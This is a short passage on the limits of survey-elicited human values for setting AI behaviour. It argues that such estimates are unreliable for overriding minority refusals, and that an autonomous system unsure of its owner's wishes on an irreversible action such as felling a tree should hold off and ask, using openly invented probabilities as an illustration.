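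Elicited values are not reliable enough to use for putting a price on something people hold sacred, or for showing that a minority's refusal is mild enough to override. An estimate of what someone who refuses would accept depends on whether researchers offered her money or a symbolic concession, and on whether they let her say that no amount would be enough. Samples of a thousand people, mostly from one country or limited to those who read English, also can't settle the defaults of a system that people use all over the world.

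Irreversible actions by a system working alone need the most caution, because the system can act wrongly either when the values were measured incorrectly or when it fails to follow them. Suppose the specification has a 90% chance of correctly stating what the owner wants in some unusual situation, and the system has a 90% chance of following it. If the two are independent, the chance that both go right is 81%. These figures are invented, and no study described here gives real ones for such actions. Until someone has measured them, a system that can't tell whether the owner would object to felling a tree should leave it standing and ask her.
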